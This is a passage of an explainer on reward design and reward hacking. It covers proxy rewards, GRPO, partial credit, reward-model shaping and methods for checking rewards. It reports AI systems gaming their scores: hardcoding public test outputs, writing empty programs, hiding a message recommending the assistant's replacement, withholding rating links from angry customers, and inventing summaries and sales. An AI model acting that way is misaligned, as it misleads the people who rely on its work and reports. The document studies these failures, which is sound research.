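| Hand-written, covers all dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Hand-written, delivers dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | 23 | 0 |
| Trained with a penalty for gaming | 23 | 2 |

The learner trained on the proxy alone covered two units and delivered none. Its proxy score was one point below the maximum and its true score was the lowest possible, which is clearly gaming by the two-score test. The two hand-written policies had almost the same proxy score, so the score hardly distinguished honest work from concealment. Squaring the count or adding tiers to it would not change this, because covered and clean cells would still count the same.

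The second learner lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, so covering a unit changed its total by −1 instead of +1. It lost 2 more points if it was still carrying dirt at the last step. It trained for 800 episodes, with half of every training batch drawn from 20 recorded episodes of genuine cleaning. Its final policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four units, earning half of the possible true reward at the same proxy score.

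The recordings and the longer training may also have helped, so it is unclear how much of this came from the penalty. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the recordings in the learner's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards the first learner's. This suggests the penalty did not work well by itself. Osei also reports only one final run for each learner, on one layout.

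Osei proves that, in this grid, every unit of dirt that stops registering on the sensor has been delivered, covered or is still held by the robot at the end of the episode. The rise in the proxy score therefore equals the number of units delivered plus the number covered or still held. If a designer prevents the robot from ever covering or still holding more than K units in total, the number delivered in every episode is at least the rise in the proxy score minus K. Osei did not test this strict limit.

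The robot never receives the true reward in training, but a designer who can write this penalty could have written the true reward instead, because subtracting the number of violations from the rise in the proxy gives exactly that reward. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty aimed at known loopholes can help, but it doesn't address loopholes that nobody has thought of.

The published totals appear inconsistent in two places. For the second learner, Osei's check of the rule lists three units removed from the sensor's view, two deliveries and one violation. Since this learner covered nothing, it must have been holding the third unit when time ran out, although the text says it abandoned none. The network isn't given the number of steps remaining, so it could not have learned to hurry at the end. For the first learner, a proxy score of 23 means a rise of 3, but the check lists a rise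 of 2. A third unit left in the robot's hands would explain the score, and the rule would still hold, with three violations instead of two.

### More capable learners and worse results

A better learner is more likely to find a loophole. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulations (road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid) and wrote nine proxy rewards that differed from the true ones in known ways. They then trained neural networks of different sizes. Depending on the task, the largest network was between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

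With five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, and smaller networks had shown no sign of the drop.

In one of these cases, the learner controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward was based on average commute time, and the proxy was based on average speed. The learner merged and slowed the other traffic slightly when it used a smaller network, but with a larger one it stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving fast and left the passengers stuck.

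Suppose, for illustration, that nine cars drive at 20 metres per second while a tenth waits to merge, and that all ten would drive at 16 if it merged. The average speed is 16 with merging and 18 with waiting forever, so a learner rewarded for average speed waits. A quadratic penalty on each car's shortfall below 20 would reverse this, with an average penalty of 16 for merging and 40 for waiting. But with more than 25 cars, waiting would again score better, because the one stopped car would count for less in the average. The quadratic penalty therefore only raises the number of cars at which the loophole appears. A reward based on commute time removes the loophole, because the stopped car's commute keeps getting longer.

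Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that what a proxy measures matters more than how it weights those quantities. When the proxy used the right quantities with the wrong weights, larger networks did worse in one of four cases. When it used a different quantity for the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time, they did worse in three of four. The ninth proxy, which measured traffic only near the merge, also failed. Nine cases are too few for firm conclusions, and one of the wrongly weighted proxies, in Riverraid, led to worse results with longer training.

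Some of the five failures depend on whose goal counts as the true one. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, including emergency visits at $1,350 each and insulin at $0.32 per unit. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave so much insulin that treatment became more expensive, which a patient with good insurance might still consider a success.

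The proxies were not obviously bad, since in most cases they had a clear positive correlation with the true reward across runs, even where gaming occurred. Of the settings that Pan and colleagues checked, only the highway merge with average speed as the proxy had a negative correlation. Greater capability sometimes improved the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they scored higher on both, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane safely at the start of the level.

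### Gaming by reasoning models

The learners in those experiments exploited the reward they trained on. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested language models that had finished training, which receive no reward during the test but can read or infer how someone will score their work. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it.

Besides the invented summary and the false sales, their eight tests include a customer service agent that can withhold the rating link from angry customers, and an email assistant that can hide a message recommending its replacement. Others involve multiple-choice questions and programming problems with a faulty check. Every leading model they tested gamed the scoring at least some of the time in most of the tests. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models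 date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors.

Reasoning models are language models that reinforcement learning has trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after this training. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models. On average, gaming rose by 301 percent in the programming and data-entry tests and by 43 percent in the rest.

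Part of the increase may come from greater ability. Before the training, some models could not get far enough in the harder tests to game them, so they scored low on both the check and the intended task. The researchers also had no access to the leading commercial models' training data, so they could not tell whether those models had learned to game from flawed rewards in training or whether practice in reasoning makes gaming more likely in general.

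Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both settings gamed more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. For every model, more reasoning reduced gaming in at least one test. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at high effort.

Instructions reduced gaming, but not in every case. When the model could skip an impossible task in the data-entry test, the rate of gaming fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 percent. The same option worked less well on the programming problems. An explicit instruction not to use the particular exploit brought false sales close to zero and reduced overall gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Like Osei's penalty, such an instruction can be written only by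 someone who already knows the exploit.

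## Partial credit, pass/fail and graded scores in language-model training

In reinforcement learning, a language model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program or another model then scores the whole answer, and that score is the reward. It usually comes only once, at the end.

The language model is itself the policy, since it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts these probabilities directly. The most common method in the experiments below is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. An answer with reward R then gets the advantage

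A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The update makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 point each, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. Each update may change the probabilities only a little, and the changed model then writes the next groups of answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the full cycle.

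GRPO has no Q-values. PPO, an older method, trains a critic, but uses it only to estimate whether an answer did better than expected, not to choose the best token. The cart's starting values and incentive gaps therefore have no exact counterpart here, so the cart results carry over only by analogy. A flat reward still gives the learner no direction, which under GRPO happens when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

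### Groups in which every answer scores the same

Under a pass/fail reward, if the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, they all get the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The table shows the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Chance that one answer is right | Group of 8 | Group of 32 |
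|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |

The figures are the same for easy problems, so a model that is right 99 percent of the time also learns from only 7.7 percent of its groups of eight.

Verma's first serious run earned no reward in 156 steps, because the task was far too hard for the model. In a later run, a model with 32 billion parameters made eight attempts at each competition mathematics problem. About 70 percent of the steps had zero reward, and Verma nearly stopped the run. But the average reward in the other steps was 0.48, and the model was learning from them.

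The main argument for graded rewards is that the model can learn from a group of attempts even when all of them fail, because two wrong answers can earn different scores. Verma recommends a graded reward for that situation and considers pass/fail sufficient when the model already succeeds some of the time.

Other remedies leave the reward unchanged. Verma's fix for the 156 wasted steps was to start with an easier task. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all answers score the same and draws new prompts until the batch is full.

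Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, changed the prompt instead. They trained models to write programs in five less common languages, with a reward of 1 if a program produced the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise. For Fortran and OCaml, they asked a stronger model to turn the mistakes in some of the model's faulty programs into 10 to 20 sentences of advice, which they put before every problem.

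A success rate as low as 0.09 percent was enough for learning to start. Each batch had four problems with 32 answers each, so at that rate only about one batch in nine would contain a right answer. In both languages, the reward stayed at zero for the first several steps before the models began to improve. A pass/fail reward can therefore work from a very low but nonzero success rate, as long as the developer can run many attempts.

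### Partial credit that pays for the wrong thing

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried partial credit. One version rewarded programs that ran without errors but gave the wrong output, and another rewarded programs that passed only the public tests, which the model could see. Models were very likely to exploit both rewards. Some wrote empty programs, which run without errors. Others wrote the expected outputs of the public tests directly into the program and called the result a draft answer. The researchers went back to pass/fail.

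Keeping the partial credit small does little to prevent this on hard problems under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that one of 32 answers is an empty program that earns 0.1 points and the rest earn nothing. Its advantage is 5.57, the same as a right answer would get if it earned 1 point and the rest earned nothing. If the group instead contains one right answer and ten empty programs, the right answer's advantage is 5.37 and each empty program's is only 0.21. A small partial credit therefore has a small effect only when the group also contains a right answer. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, keeps the effect of the 0.1 points in proportion.

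Verma found the same weakness in a separate reward for correct formatting. The format score climbed to 1 while accuracy stayed at 0. Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them solved this, because a wrong answer then gets zero regardless of its formatting. But when every answer in a group is wrong, they all score zero, and the model again has nothing to learn from.

For long tasks such as filling in a web form, Verma suggests a compromise of rewarding intermediate progress only if a program can confirm it in the state of the page, for instance by checking that the fields contain the right values. Clicking on a field earns no reward. As with the upside-down Lego brick, the solution is to change what the reward measures.

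### Word overlap against exact match

The F1 score is a natural graded reward for questions with short factual answers. It combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. If the correct answer is "Novak Djokovic" and the model replies "Novak Djokovic or Roger Federer", the shares are 2/5 and 1, and the F1 score is (2 × 0.4 × 1)/(0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.57. An exact-match reward would give this reply 0.

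Verma trained a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers, on the F1 score. The score produced differences within groups, as intended, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent while the training reward held at about 0.50. With F1 as the only reward, the agent also made many needless searches.

In a more controlled comparison, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide when to use a search engine or a calculator, once with exact match as the reward and once with F1, and kept everything else the same. On five sets of questions scored by exact match, the model trained with F1 averaged 48.2 and the model trained with exact match averaged 48.0.

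Despite this near-tie, the results differed by question set. F1 raised the score from 40.4 to 41.6 on HotpotQA and from 21.1 to 22.9 on MuSiQue, a harder set of factual questions of the same kind. It lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on FinQA, which requires calculations from financial tables. A number with one wrong digit or the wrong sign may share most of its text with the right number, but it is still wrong. For a name or a place, shared text is a better sign that the answer is close to correct.

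The result may not carry over to GRPO. Kumar and colleagues used a critic that estimates the model's chance of success from each point in its work, and training compared the outcome with that estimate. The model therefore learns from a failed attempt that looked promising, even if every other attempt also failed. Under GRPO, which compares attempts with one another, the extra variation from F1 would matter more.

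### Middling answers that crowd out good ones

Partial credit can slow a model's learning even when it measures exactly what the designer wants. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that an answer with a middling reward can gain so much probability that the model takes arbitrarily longer to learn the best answer.

In the model behind their theorem, each possible answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Training changes an answer's logit at the rate

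probability of the answer × (its reward − current average reward)

A common answer with a moderate reward can therefore get a stronger push than a rare answer with a high one. The probabilities must add up to 1, so an answer becomes more likely only if its push is greater than the probability-weighted average push.

Suppose the model gives a fully right answer with probability 0.01 and a partially right one with probability 0.30, with the remaining 0.69 spread evenly over 69 wrong answers. If partial credit is 0.5, the average reward is 0.16. The push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the right answer and 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, twelve times as much, for the partially right one. The table shows how fast each probability changes at the start, relative to its size.

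| Answer | Starting probability | Growth with partial credit | Growth with pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right | 0.01 | −2.1% | +1.1% |
| Partially right | 0.30 | +7.2% | −0.2% |
| Each wrong answer | 0.01 | −3.1% | +0.1% |

When partial credit is 0.5, the right answer becomes rarer even though it has the highest reward, while pass/fail makes it more common from the start. Lowering the credit to 0.1 would let the right answer become more common at first, but less than half as fast as under pass/fail.

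The model then gets stuck. Once it gives the partially right answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.5, so training barely reinforces that answer any further. The right answer would still earn 0.5 points more than average, but this advantage is multiplied by the right answer's probability, which has become tiny. The cart that settled at position 9 under the tiered reward also stopped one tier short of the target, but because of the starting values in its table.

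Shang and colleagues prove that if the right answer has starting probability p, learning it takes time at most on the order of 1/p when the middling answer earns the minimum reward. When the middling answer earns a middling reward, escaping from it takes at least on the order of 1/p^(14/13). The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but slowly, by a factor of about 1.7 for every thousandfold reduction in p. The actual delay may be longer.

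The theorem covers a single prompt, exact calculation of each update, and answers that have nothing in common, so that training on one doesn't directly affect the logit of another. The last assumption matters most, because a language model's answers overlap a great deal. For example, a program that fails one test out of ten may be one line away from a correct program, whereas an empty program shares no code with it. Shang and colleagues also showed that if the middling and best answers are similar enough for training on one to make the other more likely, the middling answer need not delay learning the best one. If training on one makes the other less likely, the delay is even longer and the model may never reach the best answer.

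They tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO. They added two requirements to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 points for each requirement the response met, and the other gave 1 point only if it met both.

When the untrained model met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the pass/fail reward could teach it both. When the model met the two requirements about equally often at first, both rewards tended to work well.

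In some exceptions with a large initial difference, the model learned both requirements quickly with partial credit, even where it learned nothing with pass/fail. This is expected if the model almost never met both requirements by chance, or if learning the easier one made it more likely to meet the harder one. The model's initial success rate is therefore a useful but not decisive guide to choosing a reward.

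### Learned scores that rise and level off

No program can check whether advice is sensible or a summary reads well. For such tasks, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on pairs of answers that people have compared. It learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formula, the difference between two scores determines the probability that people would prefer the first answer:

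P = 1/(1 + e^(−difference))

This is the sigmoid function. It gives 0.50 for equal scores, 0.73 for a lead of 1 point and 0.98 for a lead of 4.

A reward model's accuracy in ranking answers only weakly predicts how well it trains another model. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 different reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It was usually higher, but still weak, when they excluded errors that are harmless under their theory.

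Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in the experiments for *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that the shape of the score made a large difference. They recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method compares each new answer with a reference answer from the model before reinforcement learning, and uses the estimated probability that the new answer is preferred as the reward.

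They give two reasons for this shape. First, very large rewards make the returns vary widely. PPO's critic learns by reducing its squared error, so its estimates become unreliable and the policy takes steps that are too large. Second, high scores are less trustworthy, because the reward model learned from ordinary answers and an extreme score is more likely to result from a flaw in the model. With the sigmoid, raising a lead from 0 to 1 point adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01.

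Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, on roughly 33,000 prompts. Another language model judged the results. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons the trained model won against the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for length. MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation, scored out of 10.

| Treatment of the learned score | Win rate | MT-Bench |
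|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Score unchanged | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled linearly to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference answer | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the unchanged score ruined the model. The learned score kept rising while the answers got worse, which counts as gaming under the two-score test. The sigmoid did best, but the linear rescaling came close even though it never levels off, so most of the benefit in this comparison didn't depend on the reward levelling off.

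Bounding the score was not enough to prevent gaming either, since the clipped score was also bounded. The clipping may have failed because its limits followed the running mean, so the ceiling rose whenever the model found a way to raise its scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 points did reduce gaming in a separate test. The logarithm of a sigmoid, which levels off at the top but has no lower limit, gave results between the extremes.

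The curve also has to be steep where the model starts. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right. At a lead of zero, its slope is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the standard sigmoid. The model improved slowly at first and later gamed the reward. The tokamak learners that started with the narrow reward had a similar problem.

Like the compressed Q-values in the Atari programs, the sigmoid doesn't change which answer to a prompt scores highest. If that answer is nonsense, a learner that searched for long enough would still find it, but would gain less by doing so. Developers usually also subtract a penalty when the model strays from its original behaviour, and this penalty may outweigh the last hundredth of a point.

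The other results fit this view. The sigmoid barely improved the model's peak quality during training. Its main benefit was that the model stayed good for longer, which gave the developer more time to stop training. On a second set of prompts, training on the unchanged score eventually ruined Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while training on the sigmoid kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward.

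The effect was also smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues see this as evidence that much of the benefit comes from making the critic more stable, since GRPO has no critic. GRPO also limits the effect of extreme rewards by dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.65, however far one score is above the rest.

### Equal answers with unequal scores

The same division can also magnify meaningless differences in score. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model gives four of them 5.00 and the other four 5.01. Their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four answers had been wrong and four right. If the slightly higher scores go to longer or more cautious answers, the model learns to write longer or more cautious answers.

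Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers. Their example is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave −1.3 to one correct answer, Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to another, Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

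Their argument for thresholds starts from an idealised reward model. True quality comes in whole-number levels, and the score is the quality plus an error of less than half a level in either direction. Bad answers, with quality 0, then score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good answers, with quality 1, score between 0.5 and 1.5. This model always ranks a good answer above a bad one, so it would pass the usual tests perfectly. But it also gives different scores to almost every pair of equally good answers. A threshold at 0.5 removes those differences and keeps the distinction between good and bad.

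Under pass/fail scoring, the language model learns nothing from a group of answers that all pass or all fail. This is a drawback when the problems are too hard, but here it helps, because the model could only learn the reward model's errors from such a group.

Real reward models violate the assumption about small errors, as the scores for Farah and Sock show, and nobody knows where the right thresholds are. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them for each group of answers. They score every answer four times, each time with a random 2 percent of the reward model's units switched off, and measure how much the scores vary. They put answers whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount into the same cluster, then rank the clusters. Each answer's reward is the rank of its cluster. This method lengthened training by about 15 percent.

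On a test with several correct answers per question, clustering made all four reward models less oversensitive but also removed some distinctions between right and wrong answers. For the reward model GRM, the share of equally good pairs with practically equal scores rose from 41 to 79 percent. The share of unequal pairs in which the better answer scored clearly higher fell from 97 to 83 percent.

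To test whether oversensitivity affects training, researchers built reward models with a known flaw, a bias towards hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most of the training comparisons favoured answers that followed instructions correctly. The rest, 10 percent in one version and 20 percent in the other, were between equally correct or equally incorrect answers and favoured the one with more hedging words.

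With 20 percent, a model trained on the raw score first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. When given a riddle about a place that is easy to get into and hard to leave, it first answered a casino, "possibly a nightclub or a bar". By step 112 it was using "possibly" throughout the text. The model trained on clusters settled on a casino by step 64, with little hedging, and gave the same answer at step 112. With 10 percent, training on the raw score still reduced performance, but by less.

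Clipping the most extreme 20 percent of scores worked well when hedging made up 10 percent of the comparisons, but very badly when hedging made up 20 percent. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping may sacrifice the main goal when the unwanted preference is stronger. Clipping gives the best answers one score and the worst answers another, but leaves small differences in the middle unchanged. If hedging accounts for many of those differences, the model can still earn reward by hedging.

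They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models and two strengths of the penalty for straying from the original model, and tested it on three sets of problems. This gave 24 comparisons between raw scores and clusters, each with three training runs per version. Clusters did significantly better in ten and significantly worse in none. The table gives the average scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the model scored 47.2 before this training.

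| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw score | Weak penalty, clusters | Strong penalty, raw score | Strong penalty, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

"Significant" here means a difference of more than one standard deviation. This is a lenient standard for an improvement, and it can miss a serious loss. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4. In one of the three runs, the model answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. That failure raised the standard deviation to 28.3, so the drop did not count as significant.

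The largest gains came with ArmoRM, where the raw score had badly damaged the model. Even with clusters, both ArmoRM averages stayed below the 47.2 the model scored without training. Clustering seems better at limiting the harm from a poor reward model than at getting more out of a good one. All these experiments used one language model and GRPO, so it is unclear how clusters would compare with the sigmoid under PPO.

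A designer can also set a threshold by hand. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a conversational model to respond with empathy, a quality no program can check. A reply earned 1 point only if a reward model judged it better than a reference reply rated 3 out of 5. They also removed prompts on which the model already beat the reference consistently, since it had little left to learn from them.

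### When each shape helps

Pass/fail is the better choice when a program can check the whole result and the model already succeeds sometimes. This is especially true if partially right answers are much more common than fully right ones, because partial credit could then make fully right answers rarer. A success rate of 1 percent may be enough with groups of 32 answers, but with groups of eight, most of the computing time would be wasted.

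Partial credit is useful when almost every attempt fails and better prompts or easier problems are not available. It is safest when more credit always means a better answer. In Verma's example, a model must draw a box around an object in a picture, and its reward increases with the box's overlap with the correct one. Credit for code that only runs is much riskier, since the model can earn it without getting closer to a solution.

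The tokamak learners did best with a wide reward followed by a narrow one, which suggests starting with partial credit and switching to pass/fail later. The timing matters because, under the mechanism Shang and colleagues describe, a model that switches too late may have almost stopped producing fully right answers, leaving a pass/fail reward with almost nothing to reinforce.

For learned scores, the sigmoid is best supported under PPO, where extreme rewards destabilise the critic. Clusters are more useful under GRPO when many answers to a prompt are about equally good, because GRPO magnifies small differences in their scores. If those differences reflect real quality, clustering discards useful information, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that it may slow learning and lower the best performance a model can reach.

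## Checking a reward before and after training

A designer can find some faults in a reward before training by writing down a few possible runs and adding up the points each would earn. Few people seem to do this. Of 24 practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error, mostly by watching what the trained agent did. Only two had scored example runs. Knox and colleagues learned from the researchers behind eight self-driving papers that they had all designed their rewards by trial and error.

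### Four runs of the cart

A trajectory is a run written as a sequence of states and actions. A useful list of trajectories for checking a reward contains the behaviour the designer wants, a mediocre version of it, doing nothing, ending the run early and going round in a loop. The designer should rank them by preference before calculating their returns.

On the simplified track without barriers, a cart could drive to 10 and stay, drive to 8 and stay, stand still, or drive off the left edge. Most designers would prefer these behaviors in that order.

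| Trajectory | Quadratic penalty, from 0 | Quadratic penalty, from −8 | Bounded linear bonus, from 0 | Tiered reward, from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to 10 and stay | −237.5 | −1,254.8 | 24.2 | 19.8 |
| Drive to 8 and stay | −254.3 | −1,262.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Stand still | −1,000 | −3,240 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive off the left edge | −1,601.9 | −1,078.2 | 0 | 0 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, a cart that stays in one place forever earns a return of ten times its reward for one step, which keeps the sums short. Under the quadratic penalty, a cart that stays at 0 earns 10 × (−100) = −1,000. A cart that drives from 0 to 8 earns its first linear bonus on the sixth step, so its return is 0.9⁵ × (1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 30) = 16.0. Under the tiered reward, a cart that drives to 10 earns 0.9⁸ × (1 + 0.9 × 50) = 19.8.

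The quadratic penalty ranks all four trajectories as intended when they start at 0, but it ranks driving off the edge first when they start at −8. A designer who tested only the usual starting position would miss this, so the list also needs a difficult start. The food-and-water experiment had a similar problem. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants had written a reward that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

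Both bonuses rank the best trajectory first from either start, but they also produce ties. Under the linear bonus, standing still and driving off the edge both get zero reward, so until a learner finds the target, its rewards don't favor staying on the track. Any penalty for falling off would break that tie. If reaching 10 ended the run, the list would also need a trajectory in which the cart waits at 9, because waiting there would get more reward than finishing under both bonuses.

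Adding up rewards over whole trajectories also corrects the common habit of judging each state on its own. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, 83 percent of the experts chose their reward values this way, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. This habit produced the reward function whose best policy was to drink forever.

The returns also depend on the discount factor, what ends a run and the length of a time step, so the designer has to settle these first and write them down. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described all three and the reward.

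### A score for the ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It takes every pair of trajectories that a person has compared and checks whether the reward orders the pair in the same way:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs ranked in the same order by the person and the reward, and Q is the number ranked in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

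The four cart trajectories make six pairs. The quadratic penalty scores 6/6 = 1 from position 0 but (3 − 3)/6 = 0 from position −8. The linear bonus has one tie and scores 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91 from either start. The tiered reward has three ties and scores 3/√(3 × 6) = 0.71.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the measure with a car that earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the measure equals (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

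The coefficient can mislead because it gives every pair equal weight. With four trajectories and no ties, swapping any two neighbours in the ranking gives 0.67, even though swapping the two best gives the learner the wrong goal and swapping the two worst may do no harm. The tiered reward scores only slightly higher, at 0.71, yet it ranks the right trajectory first. Checking which trajectory ranks first is therefore useful alongside the coefficient.

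When runs never end, multiplying the reward by a positive number, adding a constant to it or adding potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient. For shaping, this holds only if the two trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. A short list of trajectories can be enough, as in the food-and-water task, where scores based on 12 correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200.

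Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for that task, most of them written by Booth and colleagues' participants. When the practitioners saw only the two rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. This rose to 93 percent when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95 percent when they saw a plot of the two rankings as well. The researchers judged which reward was better by averaging over three learning algorithms and many settings, so the result does not depend on a single algorithm. But they generated the expert's ranking from the task's true score, whereas a real expert makes mistakes, and they did not account for the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

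Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had another 11 practitioners tune the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft should touch down on a pad. All 11 saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and each clip's return under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change.

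Agents trained on the rewards of those six landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts on average, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The group with the coefficient also reported a 30 percent lower workload, but its members still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group. To avoid this manual work, Muslimani and colleagues built a smooth version of the coefficient that a program can maximise directly. On Lunar Lander and two other standard tasks, this version did at least as well as the usual method of learning a reward from preferences.

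### Imagined trajectories

Anyone can write down trajectories for a cart by hand, but trajectories for a pandemic or a motorway usually have to come from a simulator or the real system, and collecting them may be slow, expensive or dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) proposes a method, EARS, that needs neither a simulator nor the real system.

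1. Two language models, one in the role of a stakeholder and one in the role of a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable quantities. For lockdown rules, these might be the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The models write code for each quantity and guess the range of its total over a run.
2. A program draws random totals from these ranges. Each set of totals is an imagined trajectory, which may be physically impossible.
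3. The program looks for two imagined trajectories whose order is still uncertain given the earlier answers, and which differ in at most two quantities. A person or a language model says which is better.
4. After many such answers, the program fits a weight to each quantity. The reward is the weighted sum.

The questions in step 3 determine the reward's weights but not its shape. For instance, if the only quantity is distance from a target, the reward cannot be higher for several small errors than for one large error that is smaller than their sum. To make that possible, the models would have to choose squared distance, or a count of large errors, as a quantity in step 1.

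Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, with two target rewards for each. A language model answered the questions after reading a description of the goal, worded as a careful person might have written it. For comparison, the researchers also had a model write a reward directly from the same description. They then used the coefficient to compare each resulting reward with the target reward on 500 real trajectories.

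For the insulin reward based on health risk, the coefficient rose from 0.27 with direct prompting to 0.85 with EARS. EARS gained between 0.01 and 0.10 on three other targets and failed on the remaining two. For traffic speed combined with safe distances, it scored close to zero, below the 0.27 of direct prompting. Neither method produced a usable reward for balancing lockdowns against infections.

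More detailed descriptions did not reliably help direct prompting. On the health-risk reward, direct prompting scored 0.16 with no description of the goal and 0.21 with a description based on the target reward's code.

In another test, the answers came from the target reward, and EARS again did better than direct prompting wherever direct prompting did badly. These results are weaker evidence because, to apply the target reward to imagined trajectories, the researchers fitted a translation to the same 500 trajectories that they later used for scoring.

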